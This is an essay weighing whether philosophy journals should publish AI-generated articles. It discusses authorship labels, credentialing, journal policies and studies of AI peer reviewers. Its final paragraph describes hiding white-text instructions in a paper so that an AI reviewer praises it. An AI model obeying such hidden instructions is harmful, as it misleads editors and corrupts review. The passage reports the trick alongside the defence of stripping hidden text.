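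The "human custodian" in a competition for AI-written philosophy is a nearly pure example of the corresponding agent. Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell, philosophers at the National University of Singapore, organised the competition and allowed autonomous AI agents to enter if each had a custodian. The custodian gives a real name and email address and may handle the submission and correspondence, but does not count as the philosophical author. In October 2026, *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg 2026) described an email from an AI agent called Clips, which had generated an essay of about 2,300 words but could not enter because no human would act as its custodian. According to a note with the essay, no human supplied any premises, and the custodian would only provide a name and email address and upload the file.

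Weinberg wondered whether the email was a prank. Even if it was genuine, a human had set Clips up, named it and given it "one direction". Whether that person counts as a prompter depends on what the direction was. If Clips had found a custodian, that would have been a different person. Singer's scheme asks contributors to state their own roles, so a corresponding agent could answer truthfully without mentioning the person who set up the AI.

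The corresponding agent's role may also change during review. An agent who pastes the referees' reports into the model and sends back the result has stayed within the role, but one who decides which objections to answer, and how, has started to contribute ideas. Editors would therefore need to ask for the declaration again at acceptance, because the one made at submission might no longer be true.

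Brian Earp, one of the philosophers who wrote the preprint *Authorship Without Writing*, has tried out a different word, "schmauthorship". The preprint declares only minimal use of AI, but Claude mainly wrote the February 2026 online post in which Earp used the word. Philosophers sometimes put "schm-" or "shm-" in front of a word to name something very like the original that lacks a feature the original is supposed to need. David Enoch's "shmagent", for example, is very like an agent but lacks the aim that some theories say every agent must have. On that pattern, a schmauthor would relate to a text much as an author does, but without having written it.

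The word "schmauthor" has an advantage over Singer's list because it describes the human's relation to the text without calling the model a co-author. It would fit Goldstein and, presumably, Earp, but also someone who gave a model a vague instruction, skimmed the result and liked it. A journal that printed the word beside an article would therefore still have to explain what the person did.

| Case | Words | Main ideas | Checking | Nearest of Singer's roles |
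|---|---|---|---|---|
| The imagined Portuguese paper | AI, from a human original | Human | Human, except perhaps the translation | Author |
| Goldstein's article | Mostly AI | Human thesis, shared arguments | Human | Co-author with AI |
| Khanna, Putterman and Song's paper | Probably human | AI | Human | Author, or co-author with AI |
| The essay by Clips | AI | AI | No human checking declared | Corresponding agent |

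### What the printed estimate would mean

Even a detector that never made a mistake would analyze only the words, so its estimate would bear on only one column of the table. It might give the Portuguese philosopher's paper and the essay by Clips much the same score, although a human supplied all the ideas in the first and none in the second. The paper on spanning trees might well get the lowest score, even though its main ideas all came from a model.

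Descriptions of such a score can easily confuse AI generation with AI assistance. Noichl (2026) titled the version on his own website *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, while the version on Daily Nous describes the same 12% as involving "some AI assistance". His software scores only the text, so either description could be true of a paper with a high score. He also warns that the figure depends on the choice of detector and threshold. A journal that followed Singer's plan would therefore need to print the detector's name and version next to its estimate, or the number would mean little to readers a few years later.

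Some writers already disclose more than a role. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025), a paper written through dialogue with an AI, includes a note documenting the process. Few contributors or readers would want such a note with every article. Singer could get most of the benefit by replacing his four roles with three short questions: who wrote the sentences, where the thesis and main arguments came from, and who checked the claims and sources. Pangram could help editors check the first answer. They would mostly have to take the contributor's word for the other two, as they already do when a human author doesn't say where an idea came from.

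## What a philosophy journal is for

Singer's argument starts from the claim that journals exist to advance knowledge and understanding by publishing the best work in their field. Two hypothetical cases help to test this claim. In the first, Ruth, a philosopher, spends a year writing an article on whether we can wrong the dead by breaking promises we made to them. In the second, Ruth never writes the article, but a language model generates it word for word from Tom's one-line prompt. Tom submits it and states that he prompted the model. In each case, the editor receives only that one submission, and the reviewers recommend it.

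Nothing like this example will happen in practice, but it makes the two articles equally good, so any reason for treating them differently has to come from something other than the words. There seems to be no such reason on Singer's account, because readers could learn the same things from either article. An editor who would publish Ruth's should therefore publish Tom's and label it.

One objection is that journals are no longer needed to spread knowledge. Inframethodology (2026), a blog on academic writing, argues that good ideas find receptive audiences "willy-nilly", through working papers, conferences and emails, so publication must have some other main purpose. The mathematics publisher MSP, in *Background*, also classes dissemination as a "legacy" function of journals, along with recording who discovered something first and keeping the definitive version. If so, nothing would be lost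 if Tom put his article on a website instead.

Singer can accept most of this. He thinks journals should publish the best work and reviewers should filter out the rest. MSP lists filtering as a core function of journals, along with validation, which means establishing that a result is sound. If Tom's article were posted on a website, people could read it, but the website would give them no reason to pick it out from thousands of others. So Singer's opponents need to identify a purpose of journals that Ruth's article serves and Tom's does not. It isn't enough to point out that articles can circulate without journals.

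### Identifying talented researchers

The editors of *Philosophy & Public Affairs* described what journals are for when they banned AI-authored content in August 2026. They had just published Goldstein's article, which Claude mostly wrote, and the ban was reported eleven days after his public account of it. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins and an associate editor of the journal, posted the policy on X. According to the text reproduced by Daily Nous, journals have "at least two functions": spreading new knowledge, and the "identification and credentialing of talented researchers". Credentialing here means using publications to identify capable people for jobs, promotion and grants. The editors reason that there are many other ways to share knowledge but few other ways to credential researchers.

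Linacre thinks publishing Goldstein's article was justified because the controversy led the journal to define what it wants from an article. But the definition has two parts, and it is hard to know what to do when they conflict. The editors accept Singer's purpose as one part but give priority to the other, because they think journals are harder to replace in that role. Their argument also depends on the claim that AI-authored articles make publications a worse guide to talent.

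That step is plausible. The editors count the ability to communicate as part of talent, whether a researcher works alone or with others. Ruth's article shows that she can find an original thesis, defend it and write it up. Tom's shows only that he can write a prompt and perhaps recognize a good article. Goldstein's is some evidence of his philosophical judgment but very little evidence of how well he writes. A hiring committee that took all three articles for ordinary solo work would be wrong about Tom's and Goldstein's.

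Eva and colleagues answer this kind of worry with a sequel to their story about Bob, who writes excellent papers in his sleep but is a terrible philosopher when awake. He and Maria are the finalists for a job, and his publication record is slightly better than hers, so the committee may well hire the wrong person. Eva and colleagues regard this as the committee's problem, not the journals'. They add that a world in which nobody needed a job would probably still have something like academic publishing.

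This reply dismisses credentialing too quickly. A driving licence exists to show that someone may drive, but people also use it to prove who they are, so the agency that issues it has good reason to care about the photograph. Universities rely on journals for credentials in much the same way, whatever the journals' founders intended. Imagining a world without jobs shows only that journals have some purpose besides credentialing, which the editors of *Philosophy & Public Affairs* already accept.

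Singer's better reply is to label the article. A committee that sees "prompter" beside Tom's name will not mistake him for a talented writer, and will give him the little credit he deserves. If that works, credentialing is a reason to label Tom's article but not to reject it.

Labels only work, though, if contributors declare their roles honestly, committees see the declarations, and the labels are informative enough. Committees usually start from a CV, which lists titles and journals but would not include an article's label unless universities required candidates to copy it. A committee would also learn little about Goldstein from the label "Co-author with AI". Universities and journals could fix both of these problems, but it would be harder to ensure that contributors are honest.

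A ban depends on honesty too. If AI is already as common in published philosophy as Noichl estimated on Daily Nous, publications are a less reliable guide to talent than they were. Rules don't seem to have helped much. Richardson (2026), who directs executive education at Stockholm Business School, argues in Times Higher Education against treating human struggle as the point of research, and cites an analysis of 5.2 million abstracts from more than 5,000 leading journals. By early 2025, 70% of the journals had AI policies, but the researchers found no discernible difference in AI adoption between journals with and without them. Most of these policies required disclosure, so the finding doesn't show that bans fail, but it suggests that editors can't protect publication's value as a credential just by announcing a rule.

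Weinberg (2026) reported in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* that the Marc Sanders Foundation will offer two prizes in the philosophy of mind, its traditional one and a "pilot, one-time" prize for essays that AI may have helped to produce. Entrants for the new prize must remove anything that would reveal whether they used a model, or which one. They decide whether to label a paper as human-authored or AI-assisted.

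The advantage of this arrangement is that a committee reading a CV will see the distinction in the prize's name. The traditional prize can keep its meaning if entrants are honest. The new one is harder to interpret because AI use is "permitted (but not required)", so the winner may have written every word. A journal could similarly publish AI-generated articles in a companion journal with its own title. Committees could then tell Tom's publication from Ruth's by the journal's title, and readers would still get the article.

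The credentialing objection to publishing AI-generated articles is weaker for Singer's own journal, the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, than for *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. A pseudonymous article can help its author get a job only if the author reveals their identity to an employer, and the journal's editors publish such articles anyway because they think the arguments are worth having. If they rejected Tom's article because it credentials nobody, they would have to explain why they accept work from people who never intend to come forward. Pseudonymous authors can still claim credit later, which is a reason to protect that option for those who want it, but publishing Tom's article with a label would not take it away.

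### Evidence about evidence

In July 2026, Eric Schwitzgebel argued that a human expert's authorship is evidence of quality. His argument concerns readers, not hiring committees. Daily Nous quoted him as saying that this holds "even if the text is exactly the same", so he would treat Ruth's article differently from Tom's.

He calls this "evidence about evidence". An article offers evidence for a philosophical view, and knowing who wrote it is evidence of how good that evidence is likely to be. Schwitzgebel thinks journals increasingly exist to supply this second kind of evidence. When an article appears in *Noûs* or *Ethics*, readers learn that several experts judged it worthy by demanding standards.

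Readers use this sort of evidence to decide what to read and how far to trust the details without looking up the sources. Schwitzgebel adds that it helps them decide how much of an author's phrasing, habits of thought and unstated assumptions to absorb along with the argument. He thinks experts choose words with a sensitivity they may not be aware of, so readers have more reason to be relaxed about absorbing an expert's prose than a model's.

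Ruth's and Tom's articles are identical, so if "usually" is a better word than "always" in her fourth paragraph, it is also better in his. The only difference is that readers have more reason to assume, before checking, that Ruth's word is right. Someone who checked every sentence would not need to know who wrote the article. But hardly anyone reads like that, so most readers would reasonably trust Ruth's article more.

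A commenter called Meme described this lack of trust on Daily Nous. Meme had been giving Claude half-written papers to see what it would produce, and sometimes found its reasoning hard to follow. Meme had always assumed that a difficult passage by a human author was coherent and would reward the effort, but didn't have that confidence in Claude. Another commenter, Jessie Ewesmont, reported the same experience. If it is common, readers will give up sooner on Tom's article than on Ruth's and understand less of it, although the texts are identical. Singer can't dismiss this as irrelevant to the purpose of journals, because it affects how much understanding an article produces.

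Singer's best reply comes from Dale Miller, who argued that publication in a good journal restores readers' reason to keep reading. A commenter called "Grumpy Logician" answered that the author has usually thought about the topic far more deeply than anyone else, so the author's judgment counts for something beyond the reviewers'. Miller agreed that he would rather read a philosopher he respects. But if the same journal published one paper by a human he knew nothing about and another by an AI, he wasn't sure how much more inclined he should be to read the human's.

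Miller is right that a good journal narrows the gap between AI-generated and human-written articles. But reviewers make mistakes, so they can't close the gap while good articles are rarer among AI-generated submissions. The editor could reduce the remaining doubt about Tom's article by having somebody check every citation.

Eva and colleagues answer a similar objection by imagining Bill, a philosopher everyone knows is bad at philosophy. He gives incoherent talks, and his few published papers are among the worst in print. Then a top journal accepts his latest paper. Eva and colleagues think his reputation is irrelevant to whether the paper is acceptable, and that an editor might even be delighted for him. They are right that the journal should publish it, but a sensible editor would probably have read the reports on Bill's paper more carefully than usual, and could do the same with Tom's.

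Eva and colleagues also contrast a journal with a news network that keeps inviting an unreliable guest. Viewers have to take the guest's word, whereas a philosophy article is supposed to contain the proof of its main claims, so readers can judge it for themselves. This is a good answer for the central argument, but it covers less of the article than they suggest, because philosophers also make claims about what Kant meant or what the existing literature has overlooked, and most readers take those on trust.

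So Schwitzgebel's argument gives the editor a reason to review Tom's article more strictly than Ruth's. It gives much less reason to reject the article once it has passed, particularly if the journal labels it. The label would provide the evidence Schwitzgebel wants readers to have, but readers may also use it to skip the article. In the same discussion, Patrick Lin argued that refusing to read anything whose author used AI is a reasonable way to cope with having too much to read, since people who write with AI can produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them. If most philosophers did that, few would read Tom's article, and publishing it would add less to knowledge than Singer expects.

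Another commenter, Eli Alshanetsky, fully agreed with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's words but worried about making human authorship a condition of acceptance, because there is no public method of verifying it. Editors would have to rely on pledges and their own sense of what sounds human, which would favour authors they already trusted. This should be a greater concern for the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* than for most journals, since some of its authors are unknown even to the editors.

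### "By persons, for persons"

The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* objects on different grounds. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors* (7 October 2026) rests on a view of philosophy as "a discipline conducted by persons, for persons", which aims "to cultivate understanding rather than merely the generation of truths".

The journal's rules on AI are strict but don't ban it completely. Authors must declare any use of AI in conceiving, researching or writing a paper, and the editors share the declaration with the referees. The journal strongly discourages authors from using AI to generate arguments, proofs or examples, or to summarise other people's work. It also discourages them from using AI to make a paper more readable, because editors and referees would generally rather see the author's own phrasing. The more an author uses AI in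 these ways, the more likely the editors are to reject the paper before any referee sees it, so Tom's article would have almost no chance.

Authors may still ask an AI for a preliminary reading list or have it write code for a formal model, and they have some latitude in papers about AI. Authors must take responsibility for everything in the paper and cannot list an AI as an author. They should also try to find and credit the sources that the AI may have drawn on.

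BJPS asks for much fuller disclosure than Singer does. A statement about AI use must appear immediately after the abstract, and the editors give the example of a paper that ChatGPT translated from German. For anything more complicated, the author must add an appendix listing the tools, the dates and the exact prompts, so that readers can reconstruct how the author used AI. Readers would learn far more from such an appendix than from the word "prompter". Its length would range from one line for Tom to perhaps more than the article itself for someone who worked as Goldstein did.

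The editors also bar themselves and their referees from sharing a manuscript with an AI, "including Pangram", the detector that Singer's journal uses, and from using AI to formulate a report. Singer's scheme requires AI reviewers and a detector, both of which this policy forbids. The ban on detectors protects authors' confidentiality, but it leaves the editors dependent on what authors tell them. An author who declares heavy AI use will probably get a desk rejection, while one who says nothing risks retraction only if somebody finds out later. The policy applies to new submissions, but the editors reserve the right to act on earlier papers if the use of AI amounted to misconduct.

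The editors call their stance precautionary in two senses. They expect to revise the policy as AI changes and as philosophers reach a more settled opinion. They also assume that being too restrictive is less risky than being too permissive.

They don't argue for that assumption, but it has some merit. Tom can send a wrongly rejected article elsewhere, or try again when the policy changes. If a journal wrongly publishes a batch of bad articles, however, other philosophers may cite them before anyone notices, and retraction is slow and unpleasant. Singer replies that a ban loses the knowledge in good AI-generated articles and that this loss will grow. But few philosophy articles are urgent, and publishing most of them three years late would be a small loss.

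The better reply is that precaution makes it harder to learn. The editors are waiting for philosophers to settle their opinion of published AI-generated articles, but philosophers can't form a well-founded one if nobody publishes any. *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published one and stopped. Caution may be safer for each journal taken separately but not for all of them together. If nearly every journal is cautious, there is a good case for one or two that are not, even if the others' policy is sensible. A journal that already invites controversy would be an obvious candidate.

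The deeper disagreement is about understanding, on which the policy is ambiguous. "For persons" suggests that the reader's understanding is what counts. If so, the policy gives no reason to treat Tom's article differently, because readers can get from it whatever they could get from Ruth's. It includes every step of the argument, example and reply to an objection that Ruth would have included, so it does more than generate truths. By contrast, a commenter on Richardson's article who works in genomics described a kind of system that predicts results from genomic data better than older methods but often gives scientists little understanding of why the predictions hold.

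"By persons" suggests that the writer's understanding matters too. Ruth knows much more about promises after a year's work, whereas Tom may not have read the article he submitted. That is a real loss, but rejecting Tom's article won't give him a year of thinking. A ban could help only indirectly, by encouraging other people to do what Ruth did. Whether it would is a question about incentives. Eva and colleagues point out that people also do philosophy by teaching, arguing with friends and writing things they never mean to publish, so journals are not the only reason anyone has to think hard.

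Understanding may also belong to a conversation rather than to any one person. Ruth can answer critics, correct a misreading and change her mind, while Tom can only go back to the model. Lazar seems to have something like this in mind for *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, a new annual series he edits. Weinberg (2026) reports in *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* that Lazar regards philosophical progress as "more than just the accumulation of true claims". Lazar thinks the series' accompanying conference is especially important now that an AI can produce a superficially plausible paper from a single prompt.

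This is the most attractive version of the view, but it doesn't clearly count against publishing Tom's article. Philosophers could discuss the article at a conference without Tom, just as they discuss Aristotle's work without Aristotle. And if people come to understand each other's views at conferences, then journals are not essential for that purpose. The editors of *Philosophy & Public Affairs* discounted the spread of knowledge as a reason for publishing because knowledge can spread in other ways, and Singer could discount conversation because it can also happen outside journals.

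The remaining objection is that philosophy is something people do, so Tom's article isn't philosophy in the relevant sense, however good it is. In chess, strong players learn a lot from studying games between computers, but they don't let computers enter human tournaments. This is consistent, because a book of games exists to teach chess and a tournament exists to find out who plays it best. A philosophy journal has both purposes, since it gives readers work to learn from and shows which people do philosophy well. Tom's article can serve the first purpose but not the second, so editors who agree about everything else can still disagree about whether to publish it.

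### Whether the struggle matters

Richardson attacks the idea that the writer's effort gives research its value. He describes a panel discussion where the audience of business school faculty relaxed when they heard that AI-assisted submissions seemed to be of lower quality. Then somebody pointed out that a person who knew the field and was good at prompting could get high-quality work from a model, and the audience began defending the human struggle in scholarship. Richardson thinks this defence mainly protects academic institutions. Like Singer's remark about pride, this is a claim about motives, and it doesn't settle whether the defence is sound.

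He finds three convictions behind it: that unaided human thought produces something irreplaceable, that intellectual toil develops abilities people can't acquire otherwise, and that a contribution's value depends on how hard it was to produce. The thought experiment is a problem for the first, at least as a claim about the text, because it stipulates that the model has produced the same thing. The claim about difficulty is no more convincing. Ruth's article would be just as good if she had written it in an afternoon, and journals don't ask authors how long they took.

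Richardson's comparisons are not very strong either. He asks whether anyone would reject a cancer diagnosis because an algorithm had helped to read the scan. One commenter complained that he gave no example of a language model producing new knowledge in the humanities or social sciences. A patient can also benefit from a correct diagnosis without understanding how the software reached it, whereas a philosophy article is of little use to a reader who can't follow its argument.

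Richardson also has in mind a researcher who uses AI but still finds a meaningful question, frames it, steers the inquiry, validates the results and stakes a professional reputation on them. Goldstein did most of this. Richardson does say that if a contribution is sound, rigorous and accurately cited, "the mechanism of its production is irrelevant to its value", which would cover Tom's article as well. But his defence of AI as a tool in skilled hands doesn't extend to Tom, who did none of these things and only typed a prompt.

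Another commenter made the best argument for struggle, writing that scholars' later work often grows out of the points where they struggled. The commenter was still building on ideas from years before. This argument should appeal to Singer, because it is about effort as a means of advancing knowledge. Ruth's year on promises may lead to three more articles, while Tom has learned nothing that would help him write another. An editor who considered only the submitted article would miss this. Still, Ruth's later articles would come from her work, not from the editor's decision about Tom, and some readers of Tom's article might take its ideas further than Ruth would have.

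Richardson makes an exception for new researchers, who have to wrestle with the literature, fail and learn how to construct a problem. He thinks AI may become part of that process, but nobody can skip it. The exception matters more in philosophy than he suggests, because many people who send papers to philosophy journals are graduate students or recently were. A supervisor would have good reason to stop a student from doing what Tom did, even if the resulting article was excellent. An editor who doesn't know whether Tom is a student or a retired professor has much less reason to reject the article on those grounds.

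## Whether human and AI reviewers can judge the work

Whichever purpose editors put first, they need to know whether an article is good. Singer would have them rely on the best human and AI reviewers they can find. An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a submission and writes a report on it. Singer's test assumes that both kinds of reviewer can recognise good philosophy, and that their agreement is better evidence of quality than the opinion of either alone.

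Most research on AI reviewing comes from outside philosophy. Much of it is about whether the reports are useful, rather than whether they show which papers an editor should publish.

### Useful feedback and sound verdicts

The strongest evidence for AI reviewers comes from a Harvard study, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). It used 124 draft papers that academics had sent since 2019 to rapidPeer, which pays carefully chosen experts to write constructive reviews before a paper goes to a journal. The experts had written 134 reviews of these drafts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every draft twice, once under the same guidelines as the humans and without outside tools, and once with a purpose-written prompt and web access. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the AI and human reviews without being told which was which.

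In King and Worthington's study, GPT-5.5 ranked the AI review above the human one in 87 to 100% of pairs, depending on the comparison. They also found that the AI reviews contained no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Because an AI judge might be biased toward AI prose, they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and asked former editors of major journals to judge a sample. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the editors also preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. An AI judge's bias toward AI prose therefore probably doesn't explain the result, although human editors may like a fluent style too.

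Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, calls the method flawed. Even if it is sound, rapidPeer told its reviewers to help the author revise and not to focus on whether the paper met a particular journal's standard, which is what Singer needs reviewers to judge. A report can make correct and helpful points about a paper that should not be published. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, concludes that AI can do the reviewers' job of improving papers, but that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor and human reviewers the editor trusts.

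*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a less one-sided comparison, in which 45 scientists judged AI and human reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They rated GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human's on 48.6% of papers, and at least as good as the lowest-rated human's on 73.4%. The AI reviewers raised more significant points than the humans but were wrong more often. Overall, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro ranked between the best and worst human reviewers.

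This conflicts with the Harvard finding on errors. Claude's improvement between the two studies may explain the conflict, as may differences in how the researchers looked for errors, since a specialist can recognise a false claim about the field even when it is consistent with the manuscript.

King and Worthington cite two further studies with conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria.

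The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference that added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey in which respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human reviews on six of nine criteria. But 49.4% agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and only 14% disagreed. Among authors, 34.4% thought the AI had raised important points that the human reviewers missed, and 37.6% thought it had not.

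The closest evidence for philosophy is *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), which ranks models by how well they judge philosophical arguments. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and larger models better than smaller ones. The results could have been different, because training a model to please its users or to be safe could make it less willing to criticise an argument or to question accepted ideas. Reluctance to question accepted ideas would matter more for the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* than for most journals. A general ranking can't show whether a model marks down good arguments because their conclusions are offensive, and the journal's founders wanted to protect such arguments.

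Models may also improve every year and still be unreliable referees. Giving the models in that study a few examples encouraged them to reason more thoroughly but prevented only some of their failures. The ranking covers models up to about GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Companies have since released much stronger ones, so the ranking probably understates the ability of the models an editor could use now.

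### Which faults reviewers can find

A reviewer may be good at finding some of the seven faults on Singer's list and bad at finding others.

Poor writing is the easiest fault to see but the least useful for sorting AI-generated articles, because models usually write grammatical and orderly prose. Imprecision is harder to see in such prose, because a fluent sentence can sound exact without making clear whether the author means that something is always wrong or only usually wrong. A good human philosopher would notice this, and a model probably would too if the editor asked it to look.

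Human and AI reviewers differ in what they look for. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares 9,000 human-written and 9,000 AI-generated reviews of papers about language models from ICLR 2026, another AI conference. The two groups stressed different strengths and weaknesses, and gave different weight to how well a paper was presented. This is a reason to use both, as Singer proposes, since one may catch what the other misses. But the study used a language model to classify the comments, and it doesn't show which group was right.

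A model has trained on far more philosophy than any referee has read, so it might identify a forgotten article from 1974 that made the same argument. However, King and Worthington list a failure to recognise or reward novelty among the weaknesses that earlier researchers found in AI reviewers. A model could be good at finding earlier versions of an argument and still be bad at judging whether a new argument is worth making, which is much harder.

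Weak arguments present a different difficulty, because philosophers disagree about which arguments succeed. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog is fairly optimistic, but thinks the biggest challenge is that answers to philosophical questions generally can't be verified. This makes it hard to train a model to judge philosophy, and equally hard to find out how well it does. Researchers can measure whether a model agrees with expert philosophers, but the experts may be wrong. Human referees have the same problem, and journals have always managed without solving it.

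AI reviewers are probably most useful for finding missed objections. In the *Nature* comparison, they raised many significant points, and an editor can read an objection and judge whether it has merit. But the editor also has to spend time discarding the mistaken ones.

Somebody has to look up the sources to find disputable evidence or a misrepresented opponent, and human referees often don't. In the comments on Daily Nous, Matt L, a philosopher and editor, admitted that how many claims he looks up may depend on whether the author disclosed using AI. He sometimes reviews papers outside his main area, because editors struggle to find referees and usually want him to go ahead even after he warns them about this. A model with web access doesn't get bored, and the better-equipped version of the Harvard reviewer made an average of 12.4 searches per paper. So in practice, AI may well be better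 than people at checking sources.

### The disputed citations in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*

A dispute in two bioethics journals shows why somebody needs to do this checking. In August 2025 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published a commentary by Alexis Demas arguing that the Enhanced Games, an Olympic-style competition that permits and encourages performance-enhancing drugs, undermine ethical and health standards. In March 2026 Ognjen Arandjelović published a critique in *Bioethics*.

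Gibson (2026) recounts in *Trust, Trouble, and Generative Slip-Ups in Academic Philosophy* that part of Arandjelović's critique was ordinary academic disagreement. Arandjelović accused Demas of weak reasoning, exaggeration and inconsistency about risk and autonomy. He also alleged that the commentary cited some works that did not exist and others that did not support Demas's claims, and he treated these citations as signs that AI was involved.

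Gibson's account includes no reply from Demas. In fairness to Demas, citing false references and using a model to write the text are separate allegations. Anyone can check whether a cited work exists, but a false citation doesn't prove that a model wrote the text around it, since careless people also get references wrong.

Arandjelović's wider complaint was that reviewers, editors and readers all seemed to have missed the problem. Schuklenk, who shares Singer's view that journals should judge the work, discussed this in an editorial in the same issue of *Bioethics*. He wrote that his journal would have rejected the manuscript before peer review, because its publisher, Wiley, gives editors an automated reference check. The BMJ group, which publishes the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, apparently either lacked such a check or hadn't used it, he wrote. But he was inferring another publisher's procedures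 from one article, and comparing a rival journal with his own.

The episode helps Singer in one way, because a journal can check references for this fault without knowing who or what wrote the article. In July, Schuklenk argued on the BMJ's own medical ethics blog that editors should concentrate on what they can assess, and references are a good example. But an automated reference check mainly establishes that a source exists, and a reader still has to check whether it supports the author's claim.

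If Arandjelović is right, a respected journal's ordinary process let through a fault that a few searches would have exposed. That also counts against step 2 of Singer's argument, that editors have good grounds to believe their reviewers. Singer could reply that better reviewers were available, which is probably true, but most journals have to use reviewers like these most of the time.

*AI companies have hijacked academic norms* (Yates, 2026), a later post on the *Journal of Medical Ethics* blog, describes the criticism of a physics paper that Yates had submitted without declaring the use of AI. By Yates's account, the dispute was entirely about who Yates was, not whether the paper was correct. This is the opposite failure, since the critics apparently ignored the work.

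### The AI-generated philosophy that editors see

Reviewers' mistakes matter more when good submissions are rare, and editors seldom find a paper good when they suspect it is AI-generated. Kenny Easwaran thought only one of about a dozen such papers was promising enough to send to a referee, and he gave some of his reasons on Daily Nous. The papers set up formal machinery they never used, or promised arguments they never gave. About half seemed to argue that AI cannot be a knower or a testifier. He often saw an interesting idea and wished somebody would write a good paper about it.

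In the same discussion, the philosopher Daniel Greco said that, as an editor or a referee, he had never thought a paper was good but looked AI-generated. The papers he suspected went on for pages while saying very little, or had other serious faults, so he could recommend rejection without mentioning AI. Graham Harman described reviewing an article in which at least half the sentences were essentially lists of terms.

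Easwaran and Greco are credible because both are sympathetic to publishing AI-generated work that deserves it. So is David Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, who expects AI to drive much philosophical research and welcomes this. Yet in *AI for Philosophy* (2026), he describes many of the AI-generated papers that journals receive as "of dubious quality". All three hope for good AI philosophy and report that they aren't seeing it, so prejudice against machines is an unlikely explanation for their judgments.

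Editors can only describe the AI-generated papers they noticed. Easwaran recognised one other paper as AI-generated only after a referee had commented on it. A skilled user of a model may produce a paper that no editor suspects, and Daily Nous has published Noichl's evidence that AI-assisted text often reaches print. The editors' reports show that much of the obviously AI-generated philosophy is bad, but not how good the best AI-generated philosophy is.

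Direct tests have only just begun. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, points to efforts to test what AI can do in philosophy, including a study of AI's philosophical skills and a writing contest, which Daily Nous covered on 25 September and 1 September respectively. Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell organised the contest, for which the agent Clips could not find a human custodian.

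The *AI Philosophy Competition* allowed entrants to submit up to three essays by 31 October. A model had to generate most of each essay, although humans could give some guidance. Entrants also had to explain their methods in a report. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, Easwaran and Greco. The top three essays will win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the judges can divide another $5,000 among entrants with creative methods. They will announce the results at the end of January 2027.

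A strong winner would be good evidence for step 3 of Singer's argument, that some AI-generated articles will pass an expert review. It would be weak evidence about the average submission, because the judges will pick the best essays from people who wanted to show what AI could do. The contest also won't show how AI compares with human philosophers, since it includes no human-written essays. The reports on methods may be more useful than the ranking. If the best essays all needed weeks of human guidance, an editor should expect much less from a contributor who typed one prompt.

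### How much agreement is worth

Human reviewers often disagree about the same paper, which King and Worthington list among the well-known problems of peer review. AI reviewers can disagree just as badly. *Research Analysis* compared three AI reviewers' scores for the same papers. The lowest and highest scores differed by an average of 2.4 points on a six-point scale, and by at least three points for 49% of papers.

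Much of this came from some reviewers scoring more generously than others. One reviewer gave an average score of 2.3 and another 4.2. An editor could correct for that by looking at how each reviewer ranks a paper against others rather than at the raw score. But an editor who asked only one of them, without knowing how generously it scores, would be choosing a strict or lenient standard more or less by accident. Singer's phrase "the best reviewers we can find" gives no way to choose between them.

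When reviewers who make different mistakes agree, their agreement is strong evidence. Suppose again that only 20 of 1,000 AI-generated submissions are good, and that each reviewer accepts 80% of good articles and 10% of bad ones. One reviewer would accept 16 good articles and 98 bad ones, so only 14% of the accepted articles would be good. If the editor required two reviewers to accept an article, and they made their mistakes independently, about 13 good articles and 10 bad ones would be accepted, so 57% would be good.

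Now suppose the second reviewer is just as accurate overall but tends to be fooled by the same things and accepts half of the 98 bad articles that the first accepted. About 13 good articles and 49 bad ones get through, so only 21% of those accepted are good. If the two reviewers made exactly the same mistakes, the figure would be 14%, the same as with one reviewer. An editor who saw only two favourable reports could not tell these cases apart.

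Human and AI reviewers are likely to make some of the same mistakes. People tend to take polished prose as a sign of careful thought, but a model can produce it without careful thought. Models also learn from human writing. If most textbooks misread a passage in Hume, the model that wrote the article, the model that reviewed it and the human referee may all repeat the misreading, and their agreement would not be evidence that it was right.

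AI reviewers may also be partial to AI-generated articles. King and Worthington cite research finding that models can prefer text that other models wrote. They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to check whether an AI judge favoured AI reviews, but Singer needs to know whether an AI reviewer would favour AI articles. Many of the human reviews in the Harvard study dated from before ChatGPT, when there were hardly any such articles to review. Choosing a different model from the contributor's would not remove a general preference for AI text, and an editor could do so only if the contributor named the model, which Singer's four roles don't require.

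Contributors can also deliberately exploit an AI reviewer. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) describes the general problem. One simple trick is to insert an instruction to praise the paper, written in white text that a human reader won't see. Editors can remove hidden text before the model reads the file, so this trick is mostly a nuisance.

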